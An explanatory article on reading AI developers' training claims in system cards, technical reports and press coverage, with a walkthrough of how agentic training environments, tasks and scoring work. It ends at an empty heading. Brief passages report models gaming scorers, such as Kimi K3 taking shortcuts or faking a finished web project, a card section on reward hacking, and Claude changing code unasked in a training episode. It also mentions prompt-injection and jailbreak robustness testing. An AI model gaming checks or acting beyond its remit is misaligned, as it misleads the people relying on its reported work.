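# What AI developers say they trained a model for, and how to check it

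## What is published with a new model, and what counts as a training emphasis

A large language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to produce text of its own and, increasingly, to operate other software. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new ones every few months, and people in the field call the most capable ones frontier models. A release comes with an announcement, usually a long safety document known as a system card, sometimes a technical report, and, in Europe, a legally required summary of the training data. In these documents, the developer often mentions what it trained the model to do well, such as writing software or doing office work on a computer. These remarks tend to be short, and readers easily mistake them for claims about something else, such as how good the model is. Telling the two apart takes a little knowledge of how training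 works.

### How a model learns to fix a bug

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing, gives the example of a fault in a website's login code that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. To fix it, a programmer would open a terminal (a text window for typing commands to a computer), find the faulty file, change it and run the project's tests. The AI developer wants a model that can do the same.

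Pretraining is the first and broadest stage, in which the model processes trillions of words and learns to predict what comes next. Some of that text is source code, manuals and programmers' discussions of bugs, so by the end the model can often identify what is wrong with a login check, but it has had no practice doing a programmer's job. In its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) credits the early stages with "broad predictive competence and knowledge" but adds that they do not specify how the model should behave or solve long tasks.

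Post-training covers everything after that. The developer may train the model to imitate records of successful repairs, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning. Or it may let the model attempt repairs itself and adjust it toward the attempts that score well, which is reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs a training environment for the model to practise in. Here it would be a copy of the website's code from before the repair, inside a sealed-off virtual computer with a terminal and a scoring rule. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the parts of a task in Terminal-Bench, a standard test of terminal work: a written instruction, the virtual computer, a set of automatic tests and a reference solution. Training tasks look much the same. Some of the tests fail because of the bug and must pass once it is fixed. Others passed before the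 repair and must still pass afterward, so a model gets no credit if it fixes the login but breaks the rest of the site.

The scores then have to change the model. In one common method, group relative policy optimization, the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt earns a reward *r* of 1 or 0. The training software turns each reward into an "advantage",

A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε),

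where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Say the model tries the login bug eight times and succeeds twice. Then μ is 0.25 and σ about 0.43, so each success gets roughly +1.7 and each failure −0.6. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less so. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the scores teach the model nothing.

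Tasks therefore have to be hard but possible. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group. They heard that developers want a model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and that a task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. At those prices, a developer that buys ten thousand tasks is doing so deliberately.

During an attempt, the model searches files, edits one and runs the tests. Calling outside programs like this is called tool use, and the repair is an agentic task because the model chooses its own steps. A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into commands, feeds back the results, supplies instructions and memory, and stops the attempt when time runs out. Anthropic points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and the harness together.

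A model's score can depend heavily on its harness. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six variants of one small model on 500 bug-fixing tasks under four harnesses. On average, the variants solved 2.14% of tasks under the worst harness and 9.27% under the best. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a model and its harness developed together during training. When the researchers removed the tools and hooks (small scripts that run at set moments) that had evolved during training, but left the model unchanged, its first-attempt success rate fell by up to 7.7 percentage points.

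### Training emphasis, and what people confuse it with

A training emphasis is a kind of task or skill to which a developer deliberately gave a share of training data, training tasks or computing power. Bug-fixing was an emphasis if the developer built thousands of environments like the login one and spent computing time on them. Code that was merely collected along with the rest of the web does not count. Some cases are unclear, because doubling the proportion of code in pretraining is also a deliberate choice, and the definition sets no minimum share.

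A capability is what a model can do under stated test conditions, whatever the cause. Emphasizing a task in training may add little capability, as Le and colleagues found. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), then applied reinforcement learning solely on bug-fixing, using 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 tasks. The reinforcement learning raised the solve rate by 0.48 or 0.77 percentage points, depending on how they grouped the rewards, and the confidence interval around the larger gain includes zero. With a harness not used in training, they found no significant gain. The result shows that such training can fail, even though a developer could truthfully say it had trained the model to fix bugs. It doesn't show that such training fails in general, because training a small model on old recordings is very different from a frontier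 training run.

Developers also report gains in skills they did not specifically train for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributes any such skill to "likely" general improvement. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 was nonetheless more capable at cyber tasks than the previous version, Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave a similar account of the smaller Sonnet 5. A statement of this kind is a negative training claim. It rests on the company's word, and the distinction between security training and other training is unclear. The empty-password fault is both an ordinary bug and a security hole, so a model trained heavily on ordinary bugs has been trained on something close to security work.

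The purpose for which a company sells a product can also differ from what it trained the model to do. A developer can put an existing model in a harness with a terminal and call it a bug-fixing assistant without any new training. OpenAI's "dots", a line of always-on agents, may be an example, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes them as "built on existing model and agent capabilities". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products that are the same model with different safeguards. Training can also have no matching product. A developer might train a model on thousands of bugs, hoping that the habit of checking its work carries over to legal research, and then sell the model to law firms.

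Older cards describe a model's purpose and its training on the same page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduces a model by its uses, such as multi-step research, operating a browser and running code in a terminal. The training OpenAI describes there covers much narrower skills, such as asking the user to confirm before completing a purchase.

Benchmark scores, the results of standard tests that appear in a release, show only what the developer measured and chose to publish. Technically minded readers can mistake a long row of coding scores for a record of what the developer worked on. Anthropic reported five cyber evaluations for Opus 5, which it had not specifically trained for cyber tasks, because it tests for dangers as well as selling points. A developer can train its model heavily on fixing login bugs and publish no bug-fixing score. Developers do have a motive for secrecy,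 and Barber and Denain give keeping training priorities confidential as one reason for building environments in-house. A good score also doesn't guarantee everyday skill. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which introduces a rival test, argues that tasks in existing terminal benchmarks often diverge from what practitioners do, so a high scorer may still be poor at routine work.

### The documents that come with a release

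OpenAI published the usual material for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is for customers and the press. It includes benchmark comparisons with rival models, customer quotations, prices, and a brief claim of targeted training for professional work. Some of the improvements it reports come partly from the harness. OpenAI updated its Codex harness at the same time, and its figure of 1.9 times faster task completion on one benchmark reflects both the new model and the updated harness. A second *GPT-6 Astra* page, for business buyers, followed about a week later with the line "built for all the work businesses need to get done". This line states a purpose and doesn't necessarily reflect any training for it.

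The system card is the developer's account of a model's dangers, the tests for them and the safeguards against them. Its readers include safety researchers, officials and careful customers. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index of 28 such documents from nine developers, lists the system card for Astra at 28,000 words. In its "Model Data and Training" section, OpenAI spends two short paragraphs on training, and most of their content would apply to any of its reasoning models. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that a company's document about its own model does not become independent assurance by discussing safety.

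Technical reports, which engineers write for other engineers, are where developers describe training in detail. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for agentic coding, explains how the team built more than 100,000 bug-fixing environments in 12 programming languages, what counted as a pass, and how it varied tool names so that the model would not depend on one harness. Microsoft AI reports that it trained three specialist models with reinforcement learning, one of them for agentic coding and tool use. Such detail at least lets a reader see what the emphasis consisted of.

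OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form required by the European Union's AI Act, is seven pages long and mostly covers where the data came from. It gives quantities as ranges, so the amount of text is listed as "more than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or part of one), the highest range on the form. It also has a sentence about working with experienced professionals to create data that represents real knowledge work, which is more specific than anything in the card's section on training.

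### From model cards to system cards

These safety documents descend from the model card, a record of a model's intended uses and measured performance that was meant to fit on a page or two. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), a paper for a January 2019 conference, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that every released model should come with one. They were worried about face recognition and similar systems that failed for some groups of people, such as darker-skinned women, without any warning in the documentation. So they asked for results by group, and included example cards for a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector.

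Mitchell and colleagues designed their template to describe a finished model, and they gave training low priority. They included a heading for training data but cautioned that this information "may not be possible to provide in practice", and added that nobody should feel obliged to reveal proprietary training techniques. The lack of detail about training in today's system cards is therefore not a decline from a more open original.

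The origin of the name "system card" is less clear. Promptfoo, a vendor of AI testing software, thinks the first system card may have been the one for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and that researchers at Meta used the term even earlier. It says OpenAI began publishing system cards regularly with GPT-4 in March 2023. A system card was meant to describe the model as deployed, including its safeguards, but in practice developers use "system card" and "model card" loosely.

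The growth since then is easier to document. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts six pages of assessment in Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded a joint card for Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models at 122 pages, 36 of them on the gravest risks. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, puts the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 319 pages. The card for Opus 5 the following month had a little over 190. Its section on training data and process takes up roughly half a page, though the alignment chapter also reviews training data. The rest covers tests on weapons knowledge, hacking, deception, mental-health conversations and the model's own welfare.

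### Who relies on training claims

Buyers are the first to encounter claims about training emphasis, often second-hand. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, a note from a firm of technology analysts, repeated OpenAI's phrase "targeted training for professional environments". A company that takes such a phrase as a promise of performance may pay Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens and then run the model in a harness that does not suit it. The loss could be large, because *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey that examined the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, found that the same model's score varied between harnesses by much more than statistical error. Buyers could run their own tests instead, but according to Anthropic this takes weeks for a team that has none ready, so the temptation to trust the developer's description is understandable.

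Researchers want to know why a skill improved because the answer affects what they expect next. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren (2026) suspected that serious reinforcement learning aimed at hacking explained the leap in that skill in Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and doubted that a research breakthrough or larger-scale pretraining was the main cause. Beren was guessing from outside Anthropic. If the guess is right, the leap is weak evidence about progress in other skills, such as chemistry. If it is wrong, forecasters who rely on it will expect too little progress in those skills.

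Regulators can go wrong in a more dangerous direction, by reading a negative training claim as a limit on what the model can do. An agency that skipped hacking tests on Opus 5 because Anthropic had not specifically trained for hacking would have missed a real increase over the previous version. (The UK's AI Security Institute did run such tests.)

Investors follow training priorities because an industry now sells environments to the developers. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by Wing VC, a venture capital firm with an obvious interest in the subject, discusses which developers buy environments for coding and computer use. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. An investor who mistakes a slogan about office work for evidence of what a developer is buying could back a supplier with no customers. Even suppliers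 have incomplete information about how their environments are used. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard" to tell how much customers used the company's environments for reinforcement learning and how much they used them to produce worked examples for the model to copy.

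## Finding the training claims in a release and stating them exactly

To check what a developer trained a model to do, a reader first needs the developer's exact claim. Developers usually scatter their remarks about training over several documents, among many more remarks about the model's uses and scores. To find the claims, a reader can collect every document in the release, mark each sentence that bears on training, sort the marked sentences into five types, and write down what would make each one false.

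### Collecting and marking the sentences

For GPT-6 Astra, the collection has at least five documents: the announcement, the page for business buyers, the system card, the EU summary and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The *Safety overview* makes seven numbered points about the model's risks and safeguards, and the system card opens with nearly the same seven. Both state that OpenAI improved the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developer intends) through changes ranging from "the composition of our pre-training data" to its grading during reinforcement learning. This counts as one claim, although it appears in two documents.

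The two versions are no longer identical, probably because OpenAI kept editing the card. Its change log has six entries for September 2026. One corrects health scores that came from a misconfigured test, and another clarifies which alignment tests OpenAI constructed after training. Wording can change after release day, so it's worth saving a dated copy of everything.

Marking mostly means searching for words such as "train", "data", "learn", "built" and "designed", then discarding the false hits. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic writes that it "weighted the training data toward longer-running agentic tasks" when describing a classifier, a separate model that screens conversations for attempts at hacking. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence that Opus 5 itself was trained on agentic tasks. Another passage in the card is about training an automated attacker that Anthropic uses to probe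 Claude for weaknesses. For every marked sentence, the reader should note who trained what.

Other false hits concern the harness. On Astra's launch page, OpenAI writes that the model can keep notes when its working memory fills up during a long coding session. Users have to turn this on in a settings file for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so Codex probably handles much of the note-keeping. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to take good notes, but it doesn't claim that on the page.

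### Five types of claim

| Type | Typical wording | What would make it false | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "built for office work" | The developer had some other use in mind | Internal plans |
| Result | "gains in coding" | The new model does no better than the old one on the same tests under the same conditions | Tests, which outsiders can often repeat |
| Process | "trained on legal tasks" | The developer chose no such material or tasks for training | Training records |
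| Quantity | "more than 10,000 tasks" | The true number is lower | Training records, sometimes invoices |
| Absence | "not trained for chemistry" | The developer did choose such material or tasks | All of the training records |

Purpose claims are almost impossible to refute. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents Astra as the model "for your hardest projects" and Sol as the one "for everyday work". *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the prices as $40 per million output tokens for Astra and $10 for Sol. A company with an expensive model and a cheap one would probably describe them this way however it had trained them.

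A result claim means little without its test conditions. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 68.8% on DeepSWE, a test of 113 long programming tasks, below the 72.7% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's Astra launch page lists Opus 5 at 73.7% on the same version of the test, above Sol. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic averaged five attempts at its standard setting of maximum effort, while OpenAI lists the best score at any effort setting. The best setting may not be the maximum, since Anthropic's card describes another coding test on which Opus 5 does worse at the higher settings. An exact restatement has to name the test, the harness and the effort setting, or say that the developer didn't give them.

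Process claims are more informative when there are more ways they could be false. "We trained the model on a wide range of tasks" would be true of any modern model, but "We trained it on 20,000 accounting tasks, each with a spreadsheet to complete" could be wrong about the number of tasks, their subject or their format. When restating a process claim, the reader should keep the developer's verb and object and add nothing. If the developer gave no amount, stage or method, the restatement should make that omission clear.

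Developers usually state quantities without the duration or total needed to interpret them. According to Constellation Research, OpenAI said it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, at its Stargate site in Texas. Running 100,000 GPUs for one week comes to about 17 million GPU-hours, and running them for 90 days comes to 216 million. OpenAI's statement is consistent with either, and it doesn't show how much of the computing went to coding, office work or anything else. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gives a more complete figure, more than 700,000 GPU-hours on a stated type of chip, but OpenAI spent those hours searching for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, rather than on training.

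The meaning of an absence claim often depends on an adverb, such as the "specifically" and "deliberately" in Anthropic's two statements about Opus 5 and cyber tasks. Other absence claims depend on a technical term. In the EU summary, OpenAI states that Astra "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". This rules out starting from the trained parameters of GPT-5.6, but not training Astra from scratch on text that GPT-5.6 generated.

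Readers should distinguish absence claims from silence. A developer that never mentions legal work has not denied training for it. Silence is easy to mistake for denial in a card like the one for Opus 5, where the section title "Training data and process" suggests a full account.

### Claude Opus 5

Two sentences in Anthropic's summary at the front of the card describe where the model improved. Both name agentic coding, computer use and "long-horizon knowledge work", meaning office or research tasks that take many steps. These are result claims that compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, and the card gives scores to support them.

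In one of the two sentences, Anthropic goes further and places the "largest gains" in these three areas, a claim that is harder to state exactly. In the card's table of main results, the biggest rise in percentage points is on ARC-AGI-3, from 1.5 for Opus 4.8 to 30.2 for Opus 5. That test requires a model to work out how unfamiliar environments behave, which is not obviously coding, computer use or knowledge work. Scores rose 22.2 points on FrontierBench, a test of technical work in a terminal, and 14.9 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Anthropic can defend its ranking because a point on one test isn't worth the same as a point on another. But the summary gives no measure for "largest", so the exact claim is that Anthropic judges the gains to be largest in these three areas.

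The section on training data and process doesn't explain these gains. Anthropic lists its sources as public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It mentions removing duplicates and filtering, and spends four sentences on how its web crawler operates. It spends one sentence on post-training, describing "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" aimed at an assistant whose behaviour fits "Claude's constitution", the company's statement of the values it wants the model to have. In a short section after that, Anthropic adds that paid workers help by choosing between answers, evaluating safety and trying to make the model misbehave. Anthropic doesn't mention coding, tool use or agentic tasks in either place.

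The alignment chapter shows that the reinforcement learning for Opus 5 included agentic coding. In a review of the model's training episodes, Anthropic refers to "thousands of training environments" and prints extracts. In one episode, Claude has built a command-line feature and a user asks how it works. While preparing the explanation, Claude notices a bug, fixes it without asking, and adds six tests. An episode like this is agentic because it needs an environment with files and tools for editing them.

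The chapter on the model's welfare also prints extracts from post-training transcripts, which Anthropic searched for signs of distress. In one, Claude changes its mind 30 times over a probability problem. In another, it appears to lose its temper over a maths question with a picture. So post-training included maths and images too. None of the five training extracts in these two places shows computer use or office work, but that is weak evidence about the training mix because Anthropic picked the extracts for strange behaviour.

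Anthropic reports gains over Opus 4.8 in three areas of agentic work, under stated test conditions. Its own extracts show that it trained Opus 5 on agentic coding, but it doesn't say what share of the training was coding. In the summary and the training section, it doesn't attribute the three gains to any particular kind of training. Nor does it claim in those passages that it trained Opus 5 mainly for coding and computer use, though that may be a good guess.

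### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's "Model Data and Training" section for Astra has 110 words about training. OpenAI uses 23 of them to describe the data as diverse and filtered, partly to reduce personal information. The other 87 describe how the company's reasoning models learn, through reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI doesn't mention code, computers or office work there.

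OpenAI says more on the launch page, where it makes three types of claim in one sentence. It writes that Astra "pairs advances in computer use with targeted training for professional environments" to help with complex work. The "advances" are a result, the "targeted training" is a process, and the help with work is a purpose. The word "targeted" matters most because OpenAI uses it to claim a deliberate choice, which makes this a claim of training emphasis. OpenAI applies the word only to professional environments. It may well have trained Astra heavily on computer use, but it doesn't claim so in this sentence.

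The process claim is also very easy to satisfy, because OpenAI doesn't define a professional environment or say how much training it did. Training on a single set of accountants' spreadsheets would arguably make the claim true. A few lines later, OpenAI makes a narrower claim, that Astra is "trained to specifically pull only the context that matters" into the documents it produces. A customer can look for this behaviour. If Astra's slides were full of irrelevant background, the customer would have reason to doubt that the training worked, though not that it happened.

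The card contains process claims outside its training section, and those in its first chapters are about safety. OpenAI writes that it built new protections for under-18s into post-training and trained the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with users believed to be minors. It also used an automated attacker to train Astra against prompt injection, malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document for an agent to find. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23%.

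OpenAI's account of jailbreaks is better still, because it makes a claim about cause and offers some support for it. Astra refused a high proportion of hostile prompts, and OpenAI believes this reflects its robustness training. To see whether the resistance carried over to new attacks, OpenAI took half the test prompts from an attacker that had generated none of the training data. To prove that the training caused the resistance, it would still need to compare Astra with an otherwise identical version that lacked the training. But OpenAI does describe what the training consisted of and how it tested the effect, which it doesn't do for the "targeted training for professional environments".

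A less striking example is in the GPT-5.6 card, where OpenAI writes that it trained the models to avoid overwriting users' data without the extra-cautious instructions that earlier models had relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and level with it on a measure that also required finishing the task. Removing the instructions with little loss in performance is useful, but a reader who saw only the word "trained" might have expected a higher score.

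In Astra's release, the clearest statements about training for skill are on a page for customers, and those about training for safety are in the card. This makes sense given who reads each document, but a safety researcher who reads only the card, as many would, could miss the one sentence in which OpenAI says its training emphasized professional work.

### How press reports change the type of a claim

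Journalists have to reword what companies write, and a small change of verb can turn one type of claim into another. OpenAI's launch page for Astra has a section headed "The world's best computer use model", which is a result claim. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes the phrase correctly but then writes that Astra "is designed to navigate software much as a person does", which is a purpose claim. Franzen had OpenAI's launch materials in advance and may have taken the verb from them.

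Suppose another writer works from Franzen's article and reports that OpenAI trained Astra to navigate software as people do. The result claim has become a process claim, though nobody has made anything up. The new claim might be true, but a reader who cites it as evidence of what OpenAI trained for is citing a boast about test scores.

In the one-line description of its GPT-6.2 announcement, OpenAI promises "better professional outputs, coding, computer use, and efficiency at lower cost". Covering the release, Rojas reports "upgrades aimed at professional work, coding and computer use". OpenAI claims only that the skills improved, without saying why, whereas Rojas's "aimed at" suggests that OpenAI set out to improve them.

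Rewording can also make an attempt sound like a success. OpenAI introduces Astra as the product of research and "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) describes the model as "built on advances" in the same three areas. Given Astra's scores, some of OpenAI's bets presumably succeeded, but others may have failed, and OpenAI doesn't say which in the original sentence.

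Direct quotation avoids the problem. When a news report doesn't quote the company, the reader should look for the claim in the company's documents and, if it isn't there, treat it as the journalist's interpretation.

### How much text developers reuse

Much of what a developer writes about training in a new card comes from the previous one. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, introduces GPT-5.2 with a sentence listing three sources of data: the public internet, outside partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". OpenAI reused that sentence for GPT-5.6 in June 2026, changing little more than the name, and followed it with three sentences on filtering the data for quality, personal information and harmful content.

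In the Astra card, published in September, OpenAI cut this passage on data from 96 words to 23 and left out all three sources. The 87 words on reasoning are identical in the two cards, so about four fifths of the Astra card's text on training repeats what OpenAI had already published about an older model.

Anthropic seems to do much the same. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the training section under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary" and finds "no meaningful differences" from earlier ones. This is an experienced system card reader's judgment, not a word-by-word comparison. Mowshowitz also considers the new model moderately more capable than the old one. If the model improved while the description of its training stayed the same, that description can't explain the improvement.

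A practical way to find changes is to compare the new section with the old one in software that highlights differences, and read only what changed. A deletion doesn't necessarily mean that a practice has stopped. The Astra section no longer mentions filters for sexual content involving minors, but that is no reason to think OpenAI stopped using them. The company may have dropped the list of sources because the EU summary describes them in more detail. The comparison will be easy to repeat because OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again has a section called "Model Data and Training", right after the safety overview.

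Readers who see the same section in every card can also end up skipping the parts that change. Mowshowitz's review lists a passage on "Reward Hacking During Training" in the alignment part of the November card (reward hacking means exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored). As with Opus 5, someone interested in the training should probably start there.

### The reasons for saying little

Developers give reasons for withholding information, though in these documents the reasons mostly concern related subjects rather than the training sections. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic writes that it publishes "limited amounts" on how much AI speeds up its own research, "for competitive reasons". The card also prints the instructions Anthropic gave another Claude model for reviewing a draft of the alignment chapter. They list three kinds of material Anthropic didn't want to publish: competitively sensitive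 information, details that would draw attention to ways of misusing the model, and claims it couldn't make with some confidence.

Competition is a good reason for OpenAI to keep the details of its training secret, but a poor one for refusing to name the areas it trained for. A rival could save a great deal of money if it knew which tasks OpenAI had used, how it scored them and in what order it trained on them. But OpenAI had already disclosed one area to rivals when it mentioned targeted training for professional work on a public web page. Microsoft AI and the KwaiKAT Team have published far more about their coding models, although both may have less of a lead to protect.

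Outside readers would most like to know what share of the effort each area received, but companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have a real interest in hiding it. A rival could use it to infer where they expect the next gains to come from. This competitive argument for secrecy seems sound, though readers are worse off without the figure.

The risk of misuse is a convincing reason not to describe training tasks in a few subjects. If a developer had trained a model to design pathogens, for example, describing the tasks could help people do harm. That risk doesn't justify withholding descriptions of tasks involving spreadsheets, slides or ordinary programming, which are the skills the launch pages advertise.

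OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, discusses a related security concern, that people train their own models on the outputs of someone else's without permission. OpenAI treats this as a safety risk and stresses protecting exact reasoning traces, the model's step-by-step working. That may justify hiding the traces, but a sentence in a system card about training on legal documents gives a copier no model outputs to train on.

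That leaves Anthropic's wish not to publish what it can't substantiate. To establish that a particular batch of training caused a particular gain, a developer would have to retrain the model without that batch, which could be extremely expensive for a frontier model. A careful company might therefore reasonably say nothing about causes. But it could still say whether it built thousands of coding environments, because it can check that in its own records.

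These reasons could justify leaving out the recipes, the shares, the dangerous subjects and most claims about cause, but not a plain list of the skills that a developer trained for. Such a list would take perhaps fifty words, and OpenAI has already published part of one in its advertising. The amount of reused text suggests that the list is missing simply because the card exists to document dangers and nobody at the company gains much by rewriting the paragraph on training.

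## What a detailed account of agentic training contains

OpenAI and Anthropic say little about how they train models for agentic tasks, but several developers of open-weight models describe it at length. One of the fullest descriptions is the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), by the LongCat Team at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. The report covers every step from inventing a practice task to updating the model. It is a good guide to what a complete disclosure would contain, although it omits some of the most important numbers.

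### Building the environments

Code-sharing sites hold many real bugs along with their fixes, which an AI developer can turn into training environments. Other kinds of work, such as changing hotel reservations, have no similar public record. Meituan found few usable real examples for most tool use outside programming, so it used software to generate those environments.

Suppose the domain is hotel bookings (an invented example). Meituan's software would design a set of tools, such as one that looks up a guest and one that changes a date, and a database for them to act on. It would then generate the code and test it, with a debugging agent to help fix failures. Meituan reports that more than 95% of its tool designs become working tools. The software also maps which tools depend on others. For instance, changing a date might require a booking number that only the lookup tool can supply. Each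 domain ends up with more than 60 tools.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, described something similar a few months earlier. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports a system that generates tools, agents, tasks and worked examples of tool use, in both simulated and real environments.

A full disclosure of the training environments would define "environment", give the number in each domain and the number of tools in each environment, and identify which are real and which are synthetic. Meituan reports over 10,000 environments, each with at least 20 tools, in more than 20 domains. It doesn't give the number per domain, so one domain could have had 5,000 environments and another 50.

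### Making tasks that have a solution

Meituan starts each tool-use task from a solution, so every task has at least one. The software first picks a sequence of tools, such as finding the guest, finding the booking, checking for free rooms and changing the date. It then fills the database with records that let every step succeed. Finally, it writes the request (a guest wants to arrive two days later), a profile of the person asking, and a rubric for scoring.

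The rubric can still be wrong. For example, if it requires the original chain, a model that solves the task by another route will fail. Meituan runs several rounds of checks, which it says guarantee that any valid chain passes and incomplete ones fail.

The software then makes the environment harder by adding tools that the task doesn't need. If an added tool's records were missing from the database, a correct attempt could fail, and training would push the model away from the right behaviour. Meituan therefore adds a tool only when everything the tool depends on is already in place.

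Search tasks need a different check, because a vague question can have several right answers. Meituan builds questions from linked Wikipedia entries, makes them harder by hiding names and dates, and then has an agent look for other correct answers. If the agent finds one, Meituan discards the question.

Developers also need tasks that are hard but possible, so they usually measure how often the model solves each task and drop those it always or never solves. Readers would learn a lot from knowing how many tasks the developer generated, how many it kept, and how often a human inspector found a kept task faulty. Meituan explains its filters but doesn't give these numbers for its tool-use tasks.

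### Running the attempts

A model that has never seen a tool in use wastes most of its early attempts. Developers therefore show it worked examples first, and a developer could do a lot of its agentic training in this step. Meituan added synthetic records of agentic work to the stage between pretraining and post-training, where the model processed 540 billion tokens of increasingly long text. Meituan describes the amount of agentic data only as "moderate-scale". A percentage would have been a better measure of how much Meituan emphasized agentic work than the count of environments is.

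In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task needs its own copy of the environment, because one attempt may change a booking that another still needs to find. Meituan ran up to 32,000 environments at once on roughly 400 machines. For this step, a developer would ideally state how many attempts the model made at each task, how long those attempts were and which harness the model used.

The harness matters because a model may learn habits that work in only one harness. Moonshot varied the harness when it trained Kimi K3, released in July 2026. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a newsletter's summary of Moonshot's technical report, different groups of tasks used different combinations of tools, instructions and memory. Moonshot's software can reproduce several well-known harnesses, including rivals' products such as Claude Code and Codex.

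### Scoring the attempts and updating the model

A program can check whether a hotel database shows a guest's new arrival date, but not whether the agent's reply to the guest was clear. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a paper on synthetic office environments, uses code to score what it can check and a language model to judge the rest. A full account would give the proportion of tasks that each method scored, because a model can learn to get high scores from a lenient judge without doing the work.

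Models exploit code checks as well. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot designed its scoring assuming the model would cheat. When speeding up programs for graphics chips, K3 lost reward for shortcuts such as storing inputs or computing with less precision. A web project that faked the finished product scored zero. Details like these are good evidence that a developer took that kind of task seriously, because the developer probably learned of the shortcuts by watching models take them.

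The scores then become advantages, as in the method described earlier, where each attempt gets credit for beating the average of its group. Meituan uses a variant called group sequence policy optimization. For each attempt, the software computes a ratio

s = (p_new / p_old)^(1/L),

where p_old is the probability that the model gave to the whole attempt when it made it, p_new is the probability after some updating, and L is the attempt's length in tokens. Training then maximizes the average, over the group, of

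min(sA, clip(s, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where A is the advantage and "clip" holds s within the two limits. For a successful attempt, A is positive, so training raises s until it reaches 1 + ε, after which there is nothing more to gain. This keeps a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much. Meituan names the algorithm and prints the formula, but in that passage it leaves both ε and the number of attempts in a group as letters.

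### Mixing the domains

Tasks take minutes in some domains and much longer in others. If the software trained on attempts in the order they finished, the quick domains would be overrepresented. Meituan counters this by starting extra attempts in slow or difficult domains, so that all domains contribute comparably to each update. It also gives more attempts to tasks that the model often fails. Disclosing that the domains contribute comparably is useful because it means Meituan did not deliberately favour one tool-use domain over the others, but it doesn't cover the balance between tool use as a whole and, say, mathematics.

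Many developers train a specialist model for each area and then combine them. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek lists mathematics, coding, agentic work and instruction following among its specialists. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), by the KwaiKAT Team, describes five, for software engineering, web coding, terminal work, web search and general tasks. Moonshot trained nine for Kimi K3, one for each combination of three areas (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of effort.

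These three developers combine their specialists through on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, makes its own attempts, and a specialist in that area acts as teacher. For each token, the software compares the two models' probabilities. In a simple version, the student's reward is

log(p_teacher / p_student).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher only 0.25, the reward is about −0.69, and the student becomes less likely to choose that token again.

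The combining step can change the emphasis of the training, because a developer might spend heavily on an agentic specialist and then train the student mostly on maths. A full disclosure would therefore include the mix of tasks at both stages and any skills that got worse. *Cowork-Gym* warns that training a model directly on agentic tasks can weaken its other skills, and tests whether distillation preserves them better.

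### What the open reports disclose

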